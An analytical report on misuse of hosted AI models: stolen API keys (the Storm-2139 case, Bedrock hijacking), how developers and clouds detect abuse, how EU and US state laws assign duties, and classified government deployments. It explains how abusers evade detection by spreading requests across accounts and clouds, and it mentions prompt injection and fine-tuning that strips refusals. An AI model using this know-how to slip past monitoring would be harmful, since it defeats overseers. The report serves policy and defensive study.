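In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was using its customers' API keys to generate prohibited content on the Azure OpenAI Service. An API key is a string that a customer's software sends with each request to identify its account. Thieves had taken the keys from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, and Microsoft could not establish how they got all of them. In Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), the company alleged that the group had built a "hacking-as-a-service" scheme on these keys and used DALL-E, OpenAI's image model, to make thousands of harmful images, including intimate images of celebrities who had not consented.

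Microsoft tracks the group as Storm-2139. Its *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the group into creators, who wrote the tools; providers, who adapted them and sold access at several price levels; and users, who made the images. The group's size is uncertain. One email to Microsoft's lawyers claimed that a single service had more than 3,500 users, but this is weak evidence because Microsoft suspected that several of the emails it received came from members trying to blame each other.

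Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia in December 2024. Masada's *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content* announced the case for Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit the next month, when the court unsealed the complaint. A judge had authorised Microsoft to seize a website central to the scheme, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024). In February 2025, Microsoft named four defendants, who it said appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations.

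The seizure disrupted the group, whose members began speculating about each other's identities and posted personal details of Microsoft's lawyers online. Microsoft also referred people to law enforcement in several countries and shared information with the victims it knew of. It is unclear whether anyone went to prison. In mid-2026, *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, Microsoft's list of its legal operations, gave the seizure of domains as the result of this case and mentioned no arrests or convictions. It does report that an Egyptian court sentenced members of a phishing group to two to three years.

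Azure's checks on new customers did not help against this group, because it used the accounts of customers who had already passed them. Microsoft required customers to give an accurate name, location and contact details, and it opened the Azure OpenAI Service only to those who met its criteria. If a victim had also arranged for Microsoft not to store prompts, the thieves' prompts would not have been stored either, and Microsoft would have had no text to investigate.

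Content filters would not have caught everyone either. Microsoft found three people who had used the stolen access but did not appear to have made anything its rules prohibit. Only account information, such as where the requests came from, could have exposed them.

Microsoft alleged that one defendant had adapted the group's Azure tools for Google's cloud and held what looked like stolen Google keys, and that two others could reach several other companies' AI services. Each company could see only the requests that reached its own servers.

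### Stolen access on Bedrock and on Anthropic's own API

Security companies have found similar thefts on Amazon's platform. Permiso reported in 2024 that Bedrock had become one of the AWS services that intruders targeted most, and that some of them used the hijacked models to run uncensored sexual role-play chatbots. Sysdig investigated a case in which an intruder entered an AWS account with credentials from publicly readable storage, moved through 19 identities in the account and ran models on Bedrock at the victim's expense. Sysdig also described a marketplace on Telegram and Discord that resold hijacked access for PayPal and cryptocurrency payments.

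A victim may first notice such a theft on its bill. If it never turned on Bedrock's optional logging, it will have no record of what the intruder asked. Azure customers can turn on diagnostic logs. Graeber explains in *Artificial authentication* that these record the caller's network address with the last part hidden. If employees sign in through Microsoft's identity service, the logs also show which employee made each request. Requests made with an API key carry no such identity, so a thief's requests are harder to tell from the owner's.

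Attackers have also stolen keys from Anthropic's customers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft and extortion, used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A lone activist used only stolen keys in a month-long campaign against European political parties and media. Another group stole an AI vendor's keys for several providers' models, then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days in a failed attempt to reach an unreleased Claude model.

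According to Anthropic, thieves want these keys because they can sell them, run attacks at the victim's expense, and make the activity look like the victim's. The owner then risks a warning or a ban for something it did not do.

Some buyers of cheap access are also victims. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold discounted "Claude" access that ran on a different model. Its software stole the buyers' Anthropic credentials, which the group sold to other resellers.

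Resellers also open many fraudulent accounts of their own. Anthropic attributed campaigns to copy Claude's abilities to seven AI companies in China. In one of them, it said, Moonshot AI sent almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Each account averaged fewer than six requests a day, which is light use for an ordinary customer. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it linked to Alibaba, the traffic soon moved to a second pool.

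### What the developers' threat reports cover

Anthropic released the report on 10 September 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). It covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including hacking, fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. Anthropic chose the most notable cases and says they aren't typical, so they aren't a basis for estimating how common misuse is or how it divides between platforms.

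Anthropic does not name a cloud marketplace as the route to Claude in the cases of stolen keys, resale and copying above. Its responses suggest that most of these cases involved its own services, because it banned the accounts itself and could describe the conversations in detail. It normally could do neither for a Bedrock customer.

Anthropic's methods also depend on access to text. It says it can often see the actors in influence operations planning a campaign and writing the material before anything appears on social media. Detecting misuse can take a lot of text, as it did with a fraudulent dating service in which Claude played fictional people who sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. The instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion app and no single exchange revealed the deception, so Anthropic had to look at the operation as a whole.

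Investigations sometimes start with information from outsiders. Anthropic found an account producing Russian propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic after a tip from researchers who study the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation. If the operators had used Claude on Bedrock, neither Anthropic nor AWS would normally have had stored conversations to search.

OpenAI's threat reports of 2025 likewise mostly describe ChatGPT accounts that it had banned, and a Google report of January 2025 on government-backed hackers concerned the Gemini web app. Both companies have also warned about rivals copying their models. These reports cover the companies' own apps in much more detail than cases where another company runs the model.

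Microsoft is in a different position because it hosts OpenAI's models. It labels four of its legal operations since 2023 as "AI abuse", but only Storm-2139 involved stolen access to a hosted model. In the others, criminals sold fake Microsoft accounts, phishing kits or rented computers, and AI was one of the tools they used. The Storm-2139 case is unusual because a cloud provider described misuse of another company's model on its own platform and went to court over it.

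### What the figures count

Anthropic (2026) reports banning 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, almost eight times the 1.45 million it reported for the second half of 2025 in an earlier update (Anthropic, 2026). Harmful use may not have risen nearly as much, because the totals also include bans for breaking Anthropic's terms of service or its rules on supported countries, and a single reseller can open thousands of accounts.

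Users appealed about 398,000 of the bans in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic reversed 42,000, or about 11%. In the previous half-year, it reversed about 3% of a much smaller number of appealed bans. Broader sweeps may have caught more legitimate users, but a change in who appealed or in how Anthropic reviewed appeals could also explain the increase.

Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the first half of 2026, more than four-fifths of them from hash matching. For the previous half-year it reported 5,005 "pieces of content", a different unit, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Anthropic says it uses hash matching and classifiers to detect child sexual abuse material "on our first-party services". AWS runs its own check for such images on Bedrock and can report what it finds, so Anthropic's total may well exclude cases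 there.

Anthropic does not break down its ban total by platform, but the total probably includes few Bedrock customers because AWS controls those accounts.

### Two explanations for the few cloud cases

Published cases of misuse on cloud marketplaces are rare, although the marketplaces brought in nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. This may be because there is less misuse there. A business account on a cloud usually needs payment details and sometimes the provider's approval, while a consumer account may need little more than an email address and is easy to create in bulk. Microsoft says that one Vietnamese group created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts. Revenue is also a poor guide to misuse, since a few large companies can bring in much of the revenue while free users commit much of the abuse.

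The other explanation is that misuse on clouds is harder to see. Through 2025, a developer normally received no text from Bedrock or Azure, and AWS kept none. A cloud provider that found abuse could deal with it privately and had little commercial reason to publicise it. The Bedrock thefts above became public because outside security companies wrote about them, which suggests that the platforms' own publications leave out a good deal of the misuse.

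Both explanations are probably partly true. The number of suspended accounts on each platform relative to its traffic would help weigh them, but a low number could still mean weak detection. A better test would be to run the same staged misuse campaign, with harmless content, on a developer's API and on each cloud, and see which platforms detected it. Anthropic's mid-2026 rule that providers keep text from its most capable models for 30 days should improve detection for those models, but it won't help establish what happened earlier.

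### An invented example of linking accounts

The following example, with invented numbers, shows how much detection depends on linking accounts. An attacker sends 200 related harmful requests, five from each of 40 accounts. A classifier flags each harmful request with a probability of 10% and each ordinary request with a probability of 1%. A person reviews any account that collects three flags.

The number of flags on one account follows the binomial distribution, which gives the chance of a certain number of successes in a fixed number of independent tries. There are ten ways to choose which three of five requests get a flag, five ways to choose four, and one way to choose all five. The chance that an account collects at least three flags is therefore

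10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0081 + 0.00045 + 0.00001 = 0.00856.

The chance that none of the 40 accounts reaches review is (1 − 0.00856)⁴⁰, or about 71%, which leaves a 29% chance that at least one does. Even then, the reviewer would probably see five requests from one account and have no reason to look for the other 39.

Now suppose that the provider can tell that the accounts belong together, perhaps because they share a payment card. It counts the flags on all 200 requests and sets the threshold at eight. The expected number of flags is 20, and the chance of getting at least eight is

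1 − [P(0) + P(1) + … + P(7)], where P(k) = C(200, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9²⁰⁰⁻ᵏ,

and C(200, k) is the number of ways to choose k requests out of 200. The result is above 99.9%. For 200 ordinary requests, with 0.01 and 0.99 in place of 0.1 and 0.9, the chance of reaching eight flags is about 0.1%.

The provider could instead lower the threshold for separate accounts to two flags. That would raise the chance of catching at least one of the attacker's 40 accounts to about 97%, but it would catch only about three of them on average. It would also send about one in a thousand ordinary accounts to review, compared with one in a hundred thousand at three flags. With millions of customers, this means thousands of needless reviews.

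If the attacker divides the accounts among four cloud platforms, each platform gets 50 of the harmful requests. Suppose each platform links the accounts it can see and reviews a group once it has four flags.

| How the provider groups the requests | Flags needed for review | Chance that the attack reaches review | Chance that an ordinary group of the same size does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 separate accounts, 5 requests each | 3 | 29% for at least one account | 0.001% |
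| 40 separate accounts, 5 requests each | 2 | 97% for at least one account | 0.1% |
| 50 linked requests on each of four clouds | 4 | 75% on each cloud | 0.16% |
| All 200 requests linked | 8 | Above 99.9% | 0.1% |

At least one of the four platforms would almost certainly notice the attack. But there is a 68% chance that at least one would miss its share, and if the others did not warn it, the accounts used there would stay open.

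The calculation assumes that the flags are independent, but a classifier that misses one request will often miss others worded the same way, so linking accounts would help less than calculated. It also assumes that the provider links the right accounts. Two strangers who share an office network or a commercial VPN could look like one customer.

### What clouds can see and how companies share it

Linking accounts requires information that cloud providers often have and developers lack. A provider can see who pays, which people and programs have access, where they connect from, whether spending suddenly jumps and which other services the customer uses. In the September report, Anthropic describes a ShinyHunters affiliate who used ten AWS servers to search phone apps for passwords, and the operators of the dating service had a backend on Google Cloud. AWS and Google had the account and payment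 data for those servers, while Anthropic could see what the same people asked Claude, and either set of data might not have looked criminal on its own.

Developers have the advantage when the same method appears in many customers' conversations. Anthropic looks for irregular activity in account metadata and tries to trace a proxy network's accounts to the organisation behind them, so that it can act against all the accounts at once. It also asks some suspicious users to verify their identity and bans those who fail. On a cloud-run service, Anthropic would need the provider to supply the account data or act on its behalf.

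Companies already share information. Anthropic says it passes intelligence to authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". In the dating case, it gave details to the other AI developers whose models the operators had used, and it told Apple and Google how the apps had avoided their store checks. It also publishes some attackers' network addresses and domains, which a cloud provider can search for in its own records. But it publishes them after an investigation, when attackers may have switched to others.

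The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, offers a more regular channel. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024, so its members include all three large cloud hosts. In March 2025, the Forum announced that member companies had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Members could use it to share a new jailbreak or evidence of a weapons project. The Forum concentrates on serious risks to public safety and national security, so members may not share reports of ordinary stolen keys and chatbot fraud.

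Privacy also limits sharing, because a list of suspicious customers contains personal data and may include innocent people. Companies could compare hashes of payment card numbers or network addresses, much as they do with known abuse images, without exchanging whole customer lists. When an attacker uses a stolen account, a matching payment card would often belong to the victim. The company would then have reason to call the victim and suggest replacing the key, but not to ban them.

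## Laws that reach past the developer's own service, 2025 to 2026

Companies mostly warn each other about abusers voluntarily. From 2025, the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act turned some of the developers' promises into legal duties. All three laws put those duties mainly on the company that trained the model, even when another company runs it.

### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

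The AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which by default means any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), or arithmetic steps. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), these providers must evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The duties began on 2 August 2025, but providers have until August 2027 to bring older models into line. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had to comply at once, while Claude Opus 4, released that May, has until the 2027 deadline.

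Providers can follow a voluntary code to show that they comply. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) calls on signatories to use safeguards that withstand jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks, "taking into account the model's release and distribution strategy". A signatory may therefore use different safeguards on different platforms if they are adequate on each.

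Signatories must also send the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, a report on each model, describing the versions on offer and how their safeguards differ. The Code's definition of a version includes one with "different safety and/or security mitigations", which could well cover Claude on Bedrock if its protections differ from those on Anthropic's API. The AI Office would then receive the kind of comparison that Anthropic kept confidential for Opus 4.

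The monitoring rules are looser for other companies' platforms. Signatories must monitor their model inside AI systems that they provide or deploy themselves. Elsewhere they must do "appropriate" monitoring, and can choose from methods such as user feedback, bug bounties, searches of public forums and privacy-preserving logs. A developer could argue that it meets this standard on another company's cloud without seeing any conversations there.

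The deadlines for reporting incidents have a similar weakness. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death, but the count starts only when it learns that its model was involved. If only the cloud provider knows about an incident, the developer has nothing to report. The Code calls on signatories to give customers and other third parties a way to report incidents, and its recitals encourage agreements to share information with licensees, but it doesn't require cloud providers to sign them.

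Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to request information from providers, evaluate their models, require better safeguards, and have a model recalled from the market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three percent of Anthropic's revenue from the first half of 2026 alone would be about $490 million. The Commission could use these powers to ask Anthropic how the safeguards on Bedrock work, even though AWS runs them.

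### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's law, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers of these models must publish a safety framework and follow it if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains that the framework must describe how the developer identifies and reduces catastrophic risks, secures unreleased weights and governs internal use of its models. The statute defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, which is far more harm than most theft and fraud on cloud accounts causes.

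Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model when it makes it "available to a third party" for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Supplying Claude to AWS for resale fits that definition. The definition excludes access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model, so outside testers can start before the developer publishes anything. This exclusion doesn't cover vetted customers who get a less restricted version for their own work.

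A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or "substantially modified" model. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the report lists the model's intended uses and any "generally applicable" restrictions. A developer can therefore leave out special terms agreed with one customer. Putting the same model on a second cloud would not normally require another report, since the model is neither new nor modified.

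New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it in March 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The amendments brought it close to California's law. They made revenue, instead of computing power, the test for which developers face the additional duties, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. These large developers, too, must publish safety frameworks.

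California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to its Office of Emergency Services, while New York will give them 72 hours, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will administer the act, and the attorney general can also enforce parts of it.

### A cloud host serving another company's model unchanged

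Under the EU's AI Act, Anthropic is almost certainly the provider of Claude on Bedrock if AWS serves the model exactly as Anthropic supplied it. The Act, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines the provider as whoever develops a model and markets it "under its own name or trademark". The Commission counts a first release through a cloud computing service as placing a model on the market, and it considers a developer that uploads its model to another company's repository to be the provider.

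A developer cannot easily avoid these duties by selling only to an American partner. If the partner builds the model into a product for the EU, the Commission still considers the developer the model's provider, unless the developer has clearly excluded use in the EU.

The Act's definition of a distributor also covers those who supply "an AI system" and does not mention models. AWS would have its own duties if it built a chatbot on Claude and sold it in the EU, but it has almost none under these rules for hosting the model alone. Anthropic would have to put any requirement it needs AWS to meet in their contract.

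California and New York reach the same result by defining a frontier developer as the company that trained the model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) states that companies that only host or license others' models are not frontier developers in New York. Amazon could still be a frontier developer because of models it trains itself, but that would not make it responsible for Claude. The hosts' voluntary frameworks may also leave out models that other companies trained.

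### A bank that fine-tunes a model

In the Commission's view, a bank that fine-tunes a model becomes the provider of the modified model, and takes on a provider's duties, only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicator is whether the bank used more than a third of the computing power that went into the original model. If the bank can't find out or estimate that figure, and the original has systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴.

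A worked example, with invented figures, shows how far away that is. Training takes roughly six operations for each of the model's weights and each token of text. If the bank trains a model with a trillion weights on 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, and goes through them three times, it processes 30 million tokens. The total is

6 × 10¹² × 3 × 10⁷ = 1.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

The bank would need about 18,500 times as much training to reach the limit. Qi and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals by training it on ten examples, which on these assumptions would take about a thousandth of the bank's computing power. The Commission's indicator is a reasonable guide to new capabilities but hardly detects the loss of safeguards.

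The Commission's reasoning suggests that the developer remains responsible for modifications below the limit. Above it, the Commission shifts duties to the customer because the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee" how such large modifications change the risk. Smaller changes are presumably foreseeable, so the developer should allow for them in its own assessment. The Code also calls for developers to test their safeguards against fine-tuning attacks.

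It can also be unclear who did the fine-tuning. The Commission says in a footnote that control of the weights may be an important factor when a customer tunes a model through an API. On OpenAI's own service, OpenAI holds the weights, so the tuned copy may count as OpenAI's work. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), further training by the original provider never creates a new model under the guidelines, so OpenAI's existing duties would cover the copy. On Bedrock, AWS holds the weights and does the training, and the guidelines give no example of that arrangement.

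The bank may have other duties because of how it uses the model. If it uses the model to decide who gets a loan, the bank can fall under the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, which the EU postponed in July 2026.

In California, fine-tuning counts towards the 10²⁶ threshold, as Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains. But the statute counts only the computing power that the developer itself used or intends to use, so a bank that slightly retrains a model already above the threshold should not become a frontier developer. In the example, the bank's share is about two millionths of the threshold. The result should be the same in New York.

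### A defence agency on a classified network

The AI Act does not apply to AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". A European defence ministry that runs a model on a classified network therefore has no duties under the Act for that system. But the duties above apply to the model itself, so a developer that also sells it to European businesses is still its provider and has to assess and report on it. It is less clear whether those duties cover a version made only for the ministry. The Code lets signatories redact their reports to the AI Office only where national security laws require it, so an American developer could withhold details classified under US law.

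The Act mostly does not cover an American agency that uses the model only in the United States, because that use does not put the model on the EU market.

California's SB 53 has no general exemption for defence customers. Its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out "lawful activity of the federal government", so a developer's framework need not address what the Pentagon lawfully does with a model. The exclusion does not cover a foreign ministry, someone who steals the weights, or an official who breaks the law. A government version with fewer refusals might count as "substantially modified" and require a new transparency report, but the developer could redact the report to protect national security. New York's text follows California's closely enough that the same probably applies there.

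Other federal rules, including procurement terms and export controls, affect defence customers more directly. The US government used export controls against a frontier model in June 2026.

| Case | EU AI Act | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act, from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud host serves the model unchanged | Developer has the duties; host has almost none for the model itself | Developer has the duties | Developer has the duties; hosting alone does not count |
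| Bank fine-tunes the model | Bank becomes a provider only above about a third of the original computing power | Bank is not a frontier developer | Bank is not a frontier developer |
| Defence agency runs it on a classified network | Purely military systems exempt; developer's duties for a model also sold commercially remain | Lawful federal activity excluded from catastrophic risk; developer's other duties remain | Probably as in California |

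### Separate compliance documents

Developers' voluntary frameworks do not always cover these legal duties. In version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since July 2026, Anthropic says it will handle regulatory requirements that go beyond the policy "through separate documents". It gives SB 53 as an example, because the law defines catastrophic risk by specific thresholds while the policy uses the term in its ordinary sense. Anthropic published one such document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, in December 2025.

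The separation matters because California can fine a large developer for not following the framework it published under SB 53, while Anthropic calls its scaling policy a "voluntary framework". If Anthropic put its 2025 statement that classifiers are "consistent across environments" into its SB 53 framework, the state could in principle enforce it. Developers therefore also have a reason to say less in these frameworks. SB 53 does not list hosting partners among the required contents, so a developer could meet the requirements without explaining how Bedrock or Azure differs from its own API. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework did not mention other hosts either.

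### Objections from developers, critics and clouds

PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign Code of Practice* reported that Meta refused to sign the EU Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. Developers that don't sign still have to comply with the Act. The Commission expects them to prove compliance in other ways, and warns that they may get more requests for information. Anthropic is more favourable to regulation. Its scaling policy recommends that third parties judge developers' safety arguments, and that countries align their rules to avoid a race to the bottom.

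Critics object that the American laws were weakened considerably before adoption. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* compares the law with a stricter earlier proposal that had annual independent audits, 72-hour incident reports and fines tied to the cost of computing power. SB 53 does not require independent audits and caps fines at $1 million per violation. New York also dropped third-party audits. The lack of audits is a serious loss for models on partners' clouds, because only the developer and the host can compare their safeguards, and neither has much reason to publish an unflattering result.

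None of the three laws requires a company that only hosts a model to tell the developer about serious misuse within a few days. Cloud companies can fairly object to taking on more responsibility, because they host models from many developers, did not run the tests that revealed the dangers, and have promised customers not to read their text. But this reporting duty would not require them to read more text than they do now. California's earlier proposal, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have made operators of large computing clusters check customers who might train a powerful model there, but that duty did not cover the resale of finished models.

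## Government and classified deployments, 2024 to 2025

The AI laws in California, New York and the EU do not cover most national security use, so a model's safeguards on a government network depend on the contract and on whoever runs the servers. By the end of 2025, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI had contracts with the US Defense Department, and models from at least two of them had reached classified systems.

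### How models reach government networks

In June 2023, Microsoft began giving US government agencies access to OpenAI's models in its commercial cloud. Microsoft's *Unlock new insights with Azure OpenAI Service for government* describes how an agency's application stayed in Azure Government, a separate cloud for US public bodies, and sent queries to the models over Microsoft's private network. Like other customers, agencies had to apply to modify the content filters and switch off data logging, but Microsoft's standard advice to them was to do both, so that no government text would remain in the commercial cloud.

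Microsoft then moved the models into the government clouds themselves. Azure OpenAI gained FedRAMP High, IL4 and IL5 approval in September 2024 (Phillips, 2025, *Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for all U.S. Government data classification levels*). Approval for Microsoft's Top Secret cloud followed early in 2025, and in February the Defense Department approved the service for IL6, its level for Secret data. New models now reach these clouds quickly. Microsoft's *Announcing GPT 5.2 Availability in Azure for U.S. Government* reports that the model was in the Secret and Top Secret clouds by mid-January 2026, about a month after OpenAI released it.

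In mid-2024, Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* announced that Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet were available in AWS GovCloud, Amazon's equivalent of Azure Government, and in a separate AWS marketplace for the US intelligence agencies. Google went furthest in giving customers the hardware. In 2025 it brought its Gemini models to the air-gapped version of Google Distributed Cloud, which a customer can install in its own building and run with no connection to Google.

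Integrators add another company between a model's developer and its end user. Palantir, which makes data-analysis software for military and intelligence users, announced a partnership with Anthropic and AWS in November 2024. An analyst works in Palantir's software, which sends requests to Claude on AWS servers, and Anthropic may have no direct contract with the analyst's agency. Palantir was also an early adopter of Azure OpenAI in Microsoft's classified clouds, so it can offer competing models.

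It is hard to establish who was using which models. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed against the government that March, described Claude, based on a newspaper report, as the only frontier model on the Defense Department's classified systems. Microsoft had announced OpenAI's models for those systems eleven months earlier. Both can be true, because an approved service may have few users, or Anthropic may not have counted the older models on Azure as frontier models.

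### What an air gap does to each safeguard

Microsoft and AWS employ staff with security clearances to run their classified clouds, so they can still repair servers on an air-gapped network. The AI model's developer usually has less access.

Some safeguards were missing even without an air gap. Azure Government is an unclassified cloud with network connections, but in July 2025 Microsoft told its customers that not all abuse-monitoring features were turned on there and that customers were responsible for detecting and limiting misuse. Content filters were on by default, though agencies could apply to change them. No Azure OpenAI feature in that cloud stored customers' data, so Microsoft had no prompts to review afterwards.

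An operator can install a classifier to check every request, but may not want to, because a classifier built for the public would block a weapons analyst whose work involves asking about nerve agents. Anthropic estimated in 2025 that most repairs would take one to ten days, assuming it could push fixes to the servers. On an isolated classified network, someone has to carry each fix in and scan it for malware.

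Logs of classified use stay inside the classified system. A prompt that quotes a Secret document is itself Secret, so only people with the right clearance and a reason to see it may read it. The agency can review the logs, and it knows its users by name, which commercial providers usually don't. But the developer cannot compare the traffic with what it sees elsewhere, and the reviewer works for the organisation whose conduct may be in question. This arrangement works well against personal misuse by an employee, such as looking up a former spouse, but poorly against an improper programme that senior officials approved.

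Members of the public cannot reach a model in a classified deployment, so they cannot try jailbreak prompts on it. An adversary can still attempt prompt injection by writing instructions into an email or web page that an analyst may later import. If the attack works, the developer learns of it only if someone removes the classified details from the case and passes it on.

Anthropic's staff held the clearances they needed for classified work, according to its complaint, but clearance does not by itself give a developer control of a deployed system. *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026) quotes a court filing by Thiyagu Ramasamy, the company's head of public sector: "Anthropic does not have the access required to disable the technology." Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company argued in a later appeal filing that it has no visibility into the technology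 after deployment and no kill switch, and that the Pentagon can test models beforehand. Anthropic had strong reason to stress its lack of control, since it was answering an accusation that it might sabotage military systems, but its description fits the technology. It also means that Anthropic could not see whether anyone was breaking its usage policy.

A developer can negotiate for more control over its safeguards. OpenAI says that under its 2026 agreement for classified work, the model runs only in the cloud, behind safeguards that OpenAI operates, with classifiers it can update. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (the administration's name for the Defense Department since September 2025) adds that cleared OpenAI personnel remain involved. If the arrangement works as OpenAI describes, the company keeps much of the control it has over a commercial service, but its reviewers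 need clearances and can't easily share what they learn outside classified settings.

### Anthropic's exception clause

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), effective 6 June of that year, allowed the company to agree different restrictions with some government customers, fitted to each one's "public mission and legal authorities". The contract's restrictions and the applicable safeguards must be adequate, "in Anthropic's judgment", to mitigate the harms the policy addresses. The clause was still in the policy in November 2026.

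Anthropic announced its first exceptions that same month. Selected agencies could use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, for example to combat human trafficking, identify covert influence or sabotage campaigns, or give early warning of military activity. Anthropic kept its other restrictions, including those on disinformation, censorship, malicious cyber operations and the design or use of weapons. The exceptions applied only to models at ASL-2.

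Anthropic later put such terms in a government addendum to the policy. In its complaint, Anthropic gives foreign intelligence analysis as an example of what the addendum allows, and also lists work on "offensive and defensive cyber operations" among Claude's specialised defence uses. The company may have widened the exceptions after 2024, or it may never have counted an authorised military hack as "malicious". Outsiders can't tell which, because Anthropic described the terms without publishing them in full.

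Ordinary agencies that buy Claude through the reseller Carahsoft do so on ordinary terms, which require them to comply with the usage policy and answer Anthropic's reasonable requests for information about who they are and how they use the service. This is a workable way to check on a tax office, but a classified programme's honest answers might be secret.

### Claude Gov and its counterparts

On 6 June 2025, Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) announced versions of Claude that agencies "at the highest level of U.S. national security" were already using. Only people in classified environments had access. According to Anthropic, the models understand intelligence and defence documents better, are more proficient in important languages and "refuse less when engaging with classified information".

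The last change solves a practical problem for classified offices, where staff routinely handle documents marked Top Secret. A public model should be cautious when a stranger pastes in such a document, since it may be a leak. In its complaint, Anthropic makes the same point about military operations and threat analysis, and describes the model for classified networks as custom fine-tuned. Anthropic did this training itself, so it could choose which refusals to relax.

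Still, Claude Gov refuses less in settings where the developer has no logs and cannot close accounts. How much this matters depends on how narrow the change is. A model that summarises secret cables but still refuses to help design a pathogen has lost little of its protection against misuse. Anthropic did not publish refusal rates that would show how narrow the change was.

In January 2025, OpenAI announced ChatGPT Gov, which let agencies run the chatbot in their own Azure or Azure Government cloud. On 16 June, it launched OpenAI for Government, which brought its public-sector work together and offered custom national security models "on a limited basis" (OpenAI, 2025). It promised that every use under its new Defense Department contract would be consistent with its usage policies.

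In August 2025, GSA, the government's central purchasing agency, offered civilian agencies ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency (GSA, 2025). Google sold Gemini for Government, and in December its model was the first on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's new platform for its staff. xAI had announced Grok for Government in July, with custom models and cleared engineers. According to TRT World's *Pentagon awards $200M AI contracts to Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk’s xAI* (2025), Grok would also be available to federal agencies.

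### The 2025 Defense Department contracts

OpenAI's contract came first, in June 2025, with a ceiling of $200 million. On 14 July the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, CDAO (2025), announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, "each with a $200M ceiling". The department could spend up to $800 million in total, but it committed much less. HigherGov, a database of public contracts, lists OpenAI's award with a potential value of $1,999,999, about 1% of the ceiling, and an end date that has moved from June 2026 to June 2027. Breaking Defense (2025) noted that even the full $200 million would have been only 2% of the annual revenue OpenAI was then claiming.

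The office wanted "agentic AI workflows", in which a model uses tools to carry out a series of steps instead of answering one question. Anthropic described its award as a two-year agreement to build working prototypes "fine-tuned on DOD data". Its scaling policy required filtering for fine-tuning products but did not settle how this would work if the data were classified, since only cleared staff could then do the filtering, and only on a classified system.

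In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the department began negotiating over GenAI.mil. The department asked Anthropic to replace its usage policy with "all lawful uses", and the disagreement became a public dispute in early 2026.

### Usage policies at the end of 2025

OpenAI's policy prohibited "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company deleted the phrase but kept a ban on developing or using weapons. Google pledged in its 2018 AI principles not to build weapons, or surveillance technology that violates international norms, and removed the pledge in February 2025.

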